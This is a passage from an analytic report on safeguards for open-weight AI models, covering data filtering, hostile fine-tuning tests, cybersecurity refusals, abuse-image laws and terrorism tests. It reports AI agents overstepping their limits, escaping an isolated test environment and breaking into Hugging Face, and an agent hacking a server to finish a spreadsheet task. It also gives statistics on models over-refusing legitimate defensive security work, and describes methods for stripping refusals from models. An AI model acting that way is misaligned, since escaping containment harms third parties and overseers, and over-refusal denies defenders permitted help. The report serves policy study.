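Jin and colleagues emphasise the third row, which describes a developer that finishes all its training before deleting the experts and publishing the model. The fourth row applies to people who download the model. They have only the version without the experts, and harmless fine-tuning restores much of the lost score. For Qwen3.5, the score returned to 63.0%, almost exactly the 62.9% from before the suppression step. Fine-tuning seems to have undone the suppression there but not the deletion. An attacker who fine-tuned the model on biology papers would probably recover more.

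The method also lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%. Biology and health subjects made up 15% of the test but accounted for 57% to 75% of the loss across the three models, so the method most affects people who need a model for biology.

Another approach filters the training data and also trains the model to be worse at the filtered subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, again used medicine as the stand-in. They removed the most medical fifth of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed text for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to train on before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

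In the largest model, with about a billion parameters, filtering alone withstood training on 0.10 million tokens, while the new method withstood 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The advantage grew with model size, from only threefold in the smallest model. But two million tokens is roughly the length of a few hundred papers, which anyone could collect in an afternoon.

The 0.10 million tokens are not directly comparable with the 305 million that O'Brien's filtered models withstood, because the two tests measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, and it may learn their style and vocabulary long before it can answer exam questions. Their models were also much smaller, and the unfiltered ones had learned much less medicine. Even so, a claim that a safeguard "withstood" a given amount of fine-tuning tells readers little unless they know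 which test was used.

### Worst-case tests before release

Since no method is certain to remove the knowledge, a developer also needs to know what an attacker could do with the model. Before releasing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but not enough money to build such a model from scratch.

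They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate errors for it to find. They compared the resulting model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse.

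The original gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the hostile training, it scored higher than the human experts. The altered model still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by a single point. On four further tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The researchers concluded that the release might slightly increase open models' biological abilities but would not advance them significantly, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

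The comparison with other open models probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, because the researchers did not give those models the same hostile training. But real attackers might do better than OpenAI did. The researchers list their small training sets and simple tools as weaknesses, and they did not try putting back the documents the filters had removed.

Thinking Machines Lab followed a similar plan for Inkling in July 2026. It ran its own tests, made fine-tuned versions without refusals, and gave early access to four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, which tested the model's abilities in weapons and cyberattacks. The company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make existing dangers more accessible. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, but readers have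 to take this largely on trust because its account of the decision gives no scores for the altered versions.

A finding of "no added risk" means that an attacker would gain little by switching to the new model from one already in circulation, but both models could still be dangerous. The finding also holds only for the tests and methods used at the time, while the weights remain available to people who will have better tools later. Small increases in risk can add up over many releases, which is why Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider the absolute risk as well.

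The same comparison affects the value of filtering. Filtering matters most when a model would otherwise go beyond anything available, or when most leading developers also filter.

### Whole fields of knowledge, but not attitudes

The results for biology fit Casper and colleagues' view that filtering can have lasting effects on a model's knowledge of whole fields of science or engineering, but not on attitudes such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise technical knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, and a model that hasn't read them cannot easily guess their contents. An attitude requires no such knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere or relearn it from a few examples. To test this explanation, they attacked models that Maini's team had trained on filtered text for *Safety Pretraining*, and found that these did not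 consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

Casper and colleagues add that filtering has not given durable protection for narrow scientific topics either. This is a problem for weapons knowledge, because a biologist would want a filter to remove only the few dangerous topics. The filters that gave lasting protection removed much more than that, so a developer who wants such protection has to decide how much ordinary biology the model can do without.

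## Do refusals help or hinder cybersecurity?

Leaving a whole field out of a model is much harder to justify for cybersecurity than for biological weapons. A model finds security flaws with the same skills it uses to fix ordinary bugs, by reading code, working out what it does and noticing where it goes wrong. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) attributes models' growing skill at hacking directly to progress in software engineering and code analysis. A filter strict enough to prevent hacking would probably leave a model that few programmers wanted. Roland and colleagues confined cybersecurity to a removable module, but only in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Thinking Machines Lab also hopes to separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence, but concedes that the line between dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge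 may be too blurred to allow it.

Refusals have a similar problem, because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. An analyst who finds malware on a company's server might ask a model how the program keeps running after a restart. A criminal who wants to copy the program would ask the same question. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to spread a pathogen, but every organisation with a website needs someone to look for ways to break into it.

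### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 Hugging Face investigated a break-in by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. It had to do so without the AI models it had first planned to use.

OpenAI (2026) gave a series of hacking exercises to two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To measure their full ability, it reduced their tendency to refuse such work and switched off the filters it uses in its products. The exercises ran in an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but on 8 July the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the exercises, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems using passwords and keys left exposed online and flaws in the site itself.

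Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a case in which guardrails (refusals and filters) hindered defenders. After the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected an attack, staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct it. They first sent the events to leading closed models through the providers' paid services, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the material was full of real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. None of the attackers' data or the stolen credentials left the company during this analysis.

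Hugging Face published this account on 16 July without knowing who had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July and announced two days later that it was responsible. According to The Record, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

According to 鲍, in *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, Thomas Wolf, another of the company's founders, wrote in the *Financial Times* in September that the blocked tool was built on Anthropic's Claude Code. Its replacement was a version of GLM-5.2 that NVIDIA had extended, and staff could set its guardrails themselves.

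### Two readings

The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng saw the incident as a rebuttal to companies that call open models dangerous. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng pointed out that a closed model carried out the attack, the guardrails of other closed models hampered the defence, and an open model helped the defence. Ng still wants models to refuse requests that are clearly criminal or that seek detailed directions for hurting someone. Beyond those cases, Ng would put more effort into responsible use, and compares a model to a hammer, which nobody can make entirely safe.

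AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) quotes Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, who agreed that the guardrails were giving Chinese rivals an opening but did not want American companies simply to remove them. He wanted the companies to decide who gets which abilities, instead of applying the same refusals to everyone. In other recent attacks, hackers had got help from models by claiming to do legitimate defensive work, so a model that helps everyone who claims to be a defender would help attackers too. The models that attacked Hugging Face had safeguards that OpenAI had deliberately weakened, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident concludes that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

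Ng is right that guardrails can block defenders when they most need help, and the incident is strong evidence that defenders should keep a capable model on their own machines. But it doesn't show how many attackers the same guardrails block. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The incident is weaker evidence about safety behaviour in released weights, because the refusals came from hosted services, possibly from filters around the models. Hugging Face needed only a model that would do the work, not one stripped of its safety behaviour. A skilled defender can also remove an unwanted refusal from an open-weight model, though not easily during an attack.

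### How often models refuse defenders

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B on 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts came from people doing authorised defensive work. Software searched the replies for typical phrases to count outright refusals, deflections and vague answers that avoided useful detail.

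By this broad definition, the models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rates were highest for some of the most urgent work:

- 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off ways into a computer;
- 34.3% for malware analysis;
- 22.7% for vulnerability assessment;
- 18.9% for incident response;
- none for log analysis.

The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. Saying that the work was authorised seemed to increase refusals. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. They refused 50% of prompts that contained both an attack-related word and a claim of authorisation.

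Students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when their requests sounded alarming, which would explain part of the difference. But when Campbell and colleagues rewrote the prompts without the claim of authorisation, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the wording probably mattered too. They suspect the models had learned to associate such claims with attackers posing as security researchers. All three models date from 2024, and current models may have quite different refusal rates.

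Newer models can also misjudge the target. Jones and colleagues gave eight models from US companies 20 exercises each in finding flaws in web pages, and repeated each exercise five times. The easiest pages were obvious dummies, but when they carried the web addresses of real organisations, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of the time. In more realistic tests, the researchers inserted the flawed pages into real websites, and six of the eight models refused 5% of the exercises or fewer. The researchers wanted the models to examine the target and then refuse, but this happened in only 18 of 800 runs. Many of the refusals seem to have depended on the address alone, which an attacker can disguise.

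A low refusal rate does not make a model useful to a security team. Jones and colleagues combined willingness and skill in one score:

**utility = share of exercises solved × (1 − refusal rate)**

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74%, by far the best result. NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 120B, the open-weight model in the test, refused just 3% of the exercises but scored only 2%, because it often failed to use its tools properly. Gemini scored high because it generally complies with requests for offensive work, so it would probably be just as useful to an attacker.

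### What could a refusal go by?

Researchers disagree about what should replace these crude judgements. Campbell and colleagues want models to consider the user's intent and authority. They point out that authorisation in a real security team is explicit and other people can check it. But a model that receives only text can't check it, and anyone can claim to be a defender.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes ignoring stated intent and judging a request by its technical substance. The criteria are how much the request would contribute to an attack, how much damage could follow, how technically complex it is, how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users are likely to ask for it. The last two would favour explaining how a known piece of malware works, but not providing a finished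 program for extorting money from a hospital.

Jones and colleagues want agents to inspect the target before deciding whether to attack it. Under their proposal, agents would always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power and transport systems, would always be allowed to attack practice targets, and would decide all other cases by context. A blanket refusal for healthcare would deny help to a hospital's own security staff, who may need it most.

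For an open-weight model, weighing the content seems the most practical of these approaches, because it does not rely on an identity check or the user's honesty. It would hinder defenders less, but it would not stop anyone who removes the refusals.

### Do stripped models hack better?

Removing a model's refusals makes it more willing to attempt tasks, but the effect on its skill varies. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026), David and Gervais recorded 1,500 runs of agents on security tasks. A less restricted version of Google's Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 14.0% of runs, compared with 0.7% for the original. But the original had not been refusing, and the altered version also did better at ordinary programming, so something other than refusals probably explains the gap. A less restricted Qwen model did no better than its original, and a less restricted Llama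 model did worse.

Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, made a closer comparison using newer models, giving original and stripped versions the same tasks from two tests. In CVE-Bench, an agent must exploit known flaws in web applications. In CyberGym, it receives a program's code and a description of a flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw.

| Model and test | Tasks | Solved by the original | Solved by the stripped version |
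|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, CVE-Bench | 78 | 17 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, CyberGym | 120 | 17 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, CVE-Bench | 78 | 23 | 23 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, CyberGym | 120 | 22 | 36 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and it would not have been if a single task had come out as a tie. Zabihi and Pelaseyed also found the opposite result with commercially hosted versions of GLM, where the original solved 69 of the same 120 tasks and the stripped version solved 56.

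A search of excerpts from 650 runs of the original models found no refusals, although the excerpts left out much of the text. If the originals rarely refuse this kind of work, an attacker would gain little by removing their safety behaviour. In a further test, adding a sentence saying that the work was authorised raised the original DeepSeek model's score on CVE-Bench from 17 to 24 and lowered GLM's from 23 to 21. Neither change was statistically clear, but there was no sign of the strong penalty that Campbell and colleagues found.

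Security researchers at Cisco Talos make the same point about attackers, who mostly don't have to remove safeguards because they can choose a model that already complies. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, refused none of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tasks, and the testers did not have to modify or trick it, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Each successful attack cost about $42 to run. An earlier Kimi model had refused nearly all the biology prompts in *RefusalBench*, so Moonshot's models can evidently refuse far more often in one subject than in another.

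Well-documented attacks using models stripped of their safety behaviour are hard to find. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) reports that sellers on darknet forums were offering a model for criminal hacking in early 2025, but describes it as purpose-built. More of the known cases involve closed models, partly because their providers can see what customers do and publish reports about it. The lack of documented attacks using stripped models is therefore only weak evidence that they do little harm.

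### How far behind are open models?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The institute used two kinds of test. The first was 70 separate tasks at four levels of difficulty, in subjects such as web exploitation and cryptography, The Decoder reports. On these, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model that was four months older. In the second, an agent had to carry out a long attack on a simulated computer network by itself. There GLM-5.2 only matched a model from November 2025, seven months before its own release. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of hacking ability, put the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

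By December both sides had improved, and the gap between them was broadly unchanged. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November. Neither model completed the hardest network.

Closed models have already moved further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-defended network where the testers had not planted a way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. If open models remain 4 to 7 months behind, one should be able to do the same by about mid-2027.

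### Giving defenders a head start

Those months give defenders time to prepare. When Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. Through Project Glasswing, the company let a small group of trusted organisations use it before the public could. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to the way security researchers privately tell a software maker about a flaw, so that the maker can fix it before anyone announces it. A developer of open-weight models could give trusted organisations the same early access before publishing the weights.

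Early access helps only if the repairs reach the people at risk. A browser maker can update most of its users' browsers within days, but a small hospital may run old equipment for years, so a head start of five months may not be enough to protect it.

Vetted access is meant to separate attackers from defenders by checking who they are. OpenAI runs such a programme for security work, but added Hugging Face only after OpenAI's own models had attacked it. If a firm that well known in AI wasn't already a member, a local council or a small charity is much less likely to be one. Delangue responded that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions, "not just a few selected ones".

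Vetting also depends on the developer keeping control of the weights. De Gregorio suggests publishing most of a model openly and restricting the parts most useful for attacks, perhaps with identity checks, but admits this would be technically difficult. The developer would also have to separate hacking skill from programming skill.

Thinking Machines Lab proposes opening a model in stages. A limited group would first use it on the developer's computers, and then the public would get monitored access. Vetted defenders could also fine-tune it on those computers, for example to build tools that find and repair flaws. The company would publish the weights only if the evidence from these stages supported it. Until then it could watch for misuse and withdraw access. It has not yet decided what evidence should justify each step or how to measure whether society is ready.

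Staged release seems to work better against hacking than against biological weapons, because software makers can repair many flaws within weeks and each repair makes the eventual release a little less dangerous. One developer's delay protects very little if a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, although defenders who had early access keep what they have learned.

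None of this helps an organisation that is already under attack and has no special access. Hugging Face advises organisations to choose and test a capable model in advance and have it ready to run locally. Wolf goes further and wants the AI community to build open-weight models for defence and get them into wide use before the next attack. Attackers could download those models too, but they already have Kimi. Cost may be the bigger difficulty, because the strongest open models are so large that small defenders, like many unskilled attackers, can't afford to run them.

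### When nobody asked for an attack

Nobody at OpenAI asked its agents to break into Hugging Face, and some of the trouble began with tasks unrelated to hacking. In a training run on 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it had no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, it tried to get online by breaking into the internal server that supplied software packages. The attempt failed. Later that month, agents that needed missing files began leaving each other requests on the same server.

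Refusal training would not have helped because the request was harmless, but a developer can train a model to stop before it breaks into a system. A user who wants a finished spreadsheet has no reason to remove this restraint, but may lose it when removing the model's safeguards for another purpose. David and Gervais found that some less restricted models took unsafe actions during security work, so a team that uses such a model to analyse malware should limit what the model can access.

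OpenAI's plan after the incident includes changes to how it trains its models, tighter network controls, stronger isolation and closer monitoring of what agents do and how they reason. An open-weight release can include the effects of the training, but whoever runs the model has to supply the other safeguards and act on warnings from the monitoring.

On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network, and the staff on call advised that the hacking evaluation did not have to stop. By 4 July the agents had taken control of the package server and overloaded it until it went down. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

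## What limits the making of sexual abuse images and terrorist material?

Deleting images of child sexual abuse from the training data is the least disputed use of data filtering, because it doesn't make the model less useful for any lawful purpose, whereas removing biology or hacking material does affect legitimate scientists and programmers. A model can still produce such images without having seen one. Terrorist material is harder to filter, since much of it is ordinary knowledge put to a violent use, and developers rely mostly on refusals to limit it.

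### What analysts find

The Internet Watch Foundation is a UK charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet and has legal permission to view it. In 2025, its analysts judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos to show realistic child sexual abuse, according to *Harm without limits* (2026). The foundation's announcement *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that this was 14% more than in 2024. Videos account for all of that growth, rising from 13 to 3,443.

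Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that 6,310 AI-generated images were found in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 found in all of 2025. These figures cover only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). The earlier totals imply that the number of still images found fell from about 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,500 in 2025, so the count does not appear to have risen steadily.

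The counts also leave out images that stay on a private computer or pass through encrypted messages, because analysts cannot see them. The counts do not identify which models made the images. AI-generated material is still a small part of all the abuse material that the foundation deals with.

In the first six months of 2026, a British helpline for under-18s received 420 reports of sexual images that the children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. By the end of June the helpline had confirmed and acted on 268 reports of this kind, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some of the fakes may come from ordinary image editing.

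### Why offenders prefer open models

Like Casper and colleagues, the Internet Watch Foundation finds that offenders mostly use open models. It calls them the "tool of choice" because they run offline, accept any prompt and have no effective moderation. On some dark web forums, offenders warn each other against hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company's records could identify them, and some forums ban users who try such services.

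These warnings are unusually direct evidence that central monitoring deters people. But they come from one cautious community, and other offenders use hosted services. The foundation has found abuse images on chatbot websites, and single applications now do work that used to require several tools and some skill.

Offenders also adapt open models by making and trading small add-on files that teach a model a particular child's face or a particular act. On one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 models adapted this way, some trained to imitate known victims. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* mentions a single web page with links to models of 128 named victims. As with stripped copies of chat models, many people can use what one person has made.

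### Why deleting illegal images is not enough

Developers have legal as well as moral reasons to filter out abuse images, since possessing them is a crime in most countries. Child protection organisations keep lists of digital fingerprints that let developers find known images without anyone looking at them.

But image models can combine things they have learned separately. A model can draw an astronaut on a horse even though no such photograph exists. The Internet Watch Foundation explains that a model that recognises "child" and "sexual activity" as concepts can likewise combine them unless an effective safeguard prevents it. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved, but in image models it seems they can.

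A developer that wants to stop a model from combining sexual content with images of children therefore has to remove lawful pictures from the training data too. It can leave out sexual images of adults, which affects artists, health educators and makers of legal pornography, or it can leave out pictures of children, which affects anyone illustrating a school book. The agreement about filtering does not extend to removing these lawful pictures.

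In April 2024 two US non-profits, Thorn, which develops technology against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which works on responsible technology, published design principles that deal with this problem. They cover three stages:

- during development, companies should check training data for abuse material, remove and report what they find, keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual content, and repeatedly test whether the model can produce abuse images;
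- at release, they should assess the model first and build in protection against abusive requests, and sites that host other people's models should assess those too;
- afterwards, they should remove models and services made for abuse, and keep their safeguards up to date as offenders change their methods.

Ten companies made the commitments at the start: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The list is useful because it includes Civitai, where people share modified image models, and several developers of open-weight models. But the commitments are voluntary, and the ten included none of the Chinese companies behind many of today's leading open-weight models.

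### What happened with Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with academic and commercial partners. The model illustrates the effect of moving a safeguard from outside a model into its training data.

The first version came with a filter that compared each finished picture with a short list of sexual concepts and blacked out the matches. The filter was separate software, so anyone running the model could leave it out. The model was trained on LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images that included pornography. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the collection also contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Its makers withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024.

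For version 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI filtered the training data instead. A classifier scored each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe, and the company discarded everything above 0.1. Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, told users that an open model could not contain both children and sexual content, so one of them had to be removed.

Many users were angry. Some argued that adults should decide for themselves what to make. Others complained that the model had become worse at drawing people and no longer imitated particular artists well, although the second change came mainly from a new component for processing prompts. Stability AI accepted part of the criticism, saying that the filter had been too cautious and had removed many harmless pictures of people. Two weeks later it released version 2.1, which it had trained further with the threshold raised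 to 0.98, so that the filter removed only the pictures the classifier scored highest.

The problem returned with the third generation. Stability AI again filtered sexual content out of the training data. When it released the weights of a medium-sized version in June 2024, users quickly found that it drew badly deformed bodies, especially of people lying down. Many blamed the filtering. The company admitted that the release had fallen short of its users' standards, but the cause was never firmly established.

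Filtering the training data helped against both accidental and deliberate misuse. A teacher who asks for a picture of a woman on a beach is less likely to get a nude one, and doesn't have to install anything. Someone who wants abuse images gets a model that lacks one of the two concepts it would need to combine to make them. The detachable filter protected only the teacher, because someone who wanted abuse images could remove it.

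The benefit against determined offenders was much smaller than it could have been, because the first generation was still available. The Stanford researchers found that it remained the most popular basis for explicit images, and recommended that sites stop distributing versions without added safeguards. The main copy of one widely used version disappeared from Hugging Face in August 2024, almost two years after its release. By then, other copies were widespread. Users can also teach a filtered model about nudity with further training, which is easier than restoring dangerous biology because suitable pictures are plentiful. A data filter would have done the most good in the first release, before an unfiltered model of similar quality was circulating.

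### Sexual images of adults

Filtering training data is less effective against sexual images of adults made without their consent. The data may contain only lawful pictures of consenting adults, and the harm comes from using a real person's likeness, which the offender usually supplies. A model that has learned little about nudity is less useful for making these images, but a developer cannot filter out the faces of everyone who might become a victim.

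The offenders also differ from those on dark web forums. In 2024 people in South Korea used the messaging service Telegram to spread thousands of fake sexual images of students, teachers and others from more than 200 schools and universities. More than 80% of those arrested were teenagers, according to the Internet Watch Foundation. In a Spanish case from 2023, investigators identified 11 boys who had made or shared such images of 20 girls. Teenagers like these rarely train models. They use "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, and they might well give up if no such app were easy to find. The app's maker is the downstream developer here, and has deliberately removed the safeguards or never added them. A refusal in the original model can delay the maker, but it does not delay a teenager who uses the finished app.

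Lawmakers have therefore targeted the apps as well as their users. In England and Wales, creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one, has been a crime since 6 February 2026, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought the offence into force. A further provision, *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for producing such images. Courts must ask whether a reasonable person would consider the tool meant for that use, so a disclaimer on a nudify app probably won't protect its maker. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* briefing lists the provision on image generators among the changes already in force, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduced guidance for the police in October.

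Other countries punish more of the acts involved. Bailie (2026), in a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly on its *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, describes South Korea's law as one of the most comprehensive. Creating a sexual deepfake there carries up to seven years in prison, and possessing or watching one carries up to three.

### The law on models made for abuse

AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were already illegal in the UK, but the models that offenders adapt to make them were not. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition covers programs, electronic files and services, so it should include the small add-on files as well as complete models. People have a defence if they did not know, and had no reason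 to suspect, what they had. The Act also extends an existing ban on guides to child abuse to cover guides to making AI-generated abuse images.

A site that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. This gives sites a strong reason to act on reports, but not to search for such files.

The offence does not require developers to build in safeguards. According to the government's factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise a model for abuse. A company that carelessly publishes a general image model capable of producing abuse images would therefore not normally commit the offence.

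Prosecutors also could not use the offence straight away. DWF notes that only certain provisions of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* took effect on 29 June 2026. The official copy of the Act dated 25 August still marked the sections on abuse-image generators as not in force anywhere in the UK. By October InternetUA was describing the ban as existing law. Parliament had passed it, but that description does not show whether the government had brought it into force.

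The Act also addresses a legal obstacle to safety testing. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI could lawfully train it to be as dangerous as possible and measure the result. But a British developer could be committing a crime if it prompted its own image model for child abuse images to test whether it would produce them. The Act therefore lets the Secretary of State permit chosen organisations to possess such models for purposes such as testing what they can do. Organisations still need the minister's permission first. The Internet Watch Foundation has welcomed the change and offered to test models before and after release.

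Testing of this kind would help settle how much data filtering achieves. Outsiders can now check what a developer reports about its training data, if it reports anything, but they have no simple lawful way to find out whether the finished model can still combine the two concepts.

Elsewhere the law on the models themselves is less developed. According to the foundation, no US federal law explicitly banned abuse-image generators in March 2026, although prosecutors could bring charges over the images. One federal district court had ruled that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images. The European Union was negotiating a directive that would criminalise making, adapting and possessing models designed for abuse. In October, the foundation was still pressing the EU to act, in *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026).

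The Internet Watch Foundation wants more than bans on offenders' models. Hannah Swirsky, its head of policy, told the *Guardian* that technology companies must develop tools that people cannot use for this abuse. The public seems to agree, since 82% of UK adults in a poll for the foundation said the government should ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. No open-weight model can fully meet that standard, because users can add abilities that the developer left out. But offenders would then have to add the missing ability themselves, which in this case would mean training a model for a purpose that the new offence covers.

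### How models respond to requests about terrorism

There is no type of terrorist material that everyone agrees to delete, as there is with illegal sexual abuse images. Historians, journalists and content moderators need to read propaganda, and British law recognises journalism and academic research as excuses for possessing information useful to terrorists. Planning an attack may involve chemistry, travel, encryption and money transfers, which millions of people learn about for ordinary reasons. Developers therefore have little choice but to rely on how the model responds.

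Tech Against Terrorism's pilot study, which Adam Hadley published in July 2026, is the broadest public test of those responses. The organisation listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 23 open-weight and four closed models. Testers made each request with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as research. Both the purpose and the subject of the request had a large effect on compliance.

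The models fully refused 57% of all requests. They refused about 80% of those about explosives, but complied with roughly two thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Hadley suspects that developers built the safeguards around the questions they expected. That seems plausible, but requests about avoiding detection are also harder to handle. Advice on keeping communications private is useful to a dissident or an abused wife, so a model that refused it as readily as a question about explosives would fail many more people who mean no harm.

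Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest in the pilot, followed closely by a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Open models can therefore refuse as well as closed ones while their safety training is in place. The exact ranking is less reliable because the study had only about 90 replies per model, or three or four for each type of misuse. Two of the 27 models had been stripped of their safety training, which raised the average rate of compliance.

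Hadley also tried to measure marginal risk. For each request, the testers used automated web searches to collect what a competent person could find in a similar time, then compared this with the model's reply. About a third of all replies gave real help beyond the search results. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one such reply, and the testers judged that nine had produced accurate and usable instructions. This is a better test than counting refusals, because a model can answer a request without giving useful help. But because the test only compares texts, it does not show whether the help would enable someone to carry out an attack that they would otherwise have failed at.

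### How much do terrorists use open models?

The plots and attacks in Tech Against Terrorism's record involved at least 11 AI tools. It is unclear how many of the tools were open-weight models, or whether the attackers would have managed without them.

Other researchers doubt that AI will change terrorism much. Two months before Hadley's article, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. In their view, terrorists have preferred technology that is cheap, simple, accessible and easy to adapt, and many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical.

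Hadley accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion. A stripped open-weight model on a private computer has all of those qualities, and no provider can monitor how it is used or close the user's account. The argument works for small models, which are cheap and simple to run but less capable. It is weaker for the largest models because a terrorist group would probably need someone else to host them.

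Hadley is most concerned about people who radicalise themselves online. A single dangerous answer may matter less to them than a long exchange in which a model takes their plan seriously, corrects mistakes and removes doubts. The pilot could not test this because it gave each model one prompt at a time. These people are more like the undecided user in a crisis than a trained operative, so a chat model that discourages them might do some good.

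Even so, Hadley does not oppose open models, and calls them among the most valuable developments in the field. Hadley wants specialists in terrorism to build public tests that developers run before release, with separate scores for whether a model will help and how useful its help is. Hadley complains that US government testing agreements currently concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical risks, on the assumption that terrorism falls under one of them. If a developer finds that it can strip the safeguards from its own highly capable model, Hadley thinks a restricted release, or none, may be justified.

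The remaining proposal, from Hadley, is that model repositories and hosting firms should share responsibility with developers and users. In particular, Hadley wants firms that rent out computing power to check on customers who run stripped models at scale. These checks would miss a small model on a laptop, but they would cover the large models that few people can run on their own hardware.

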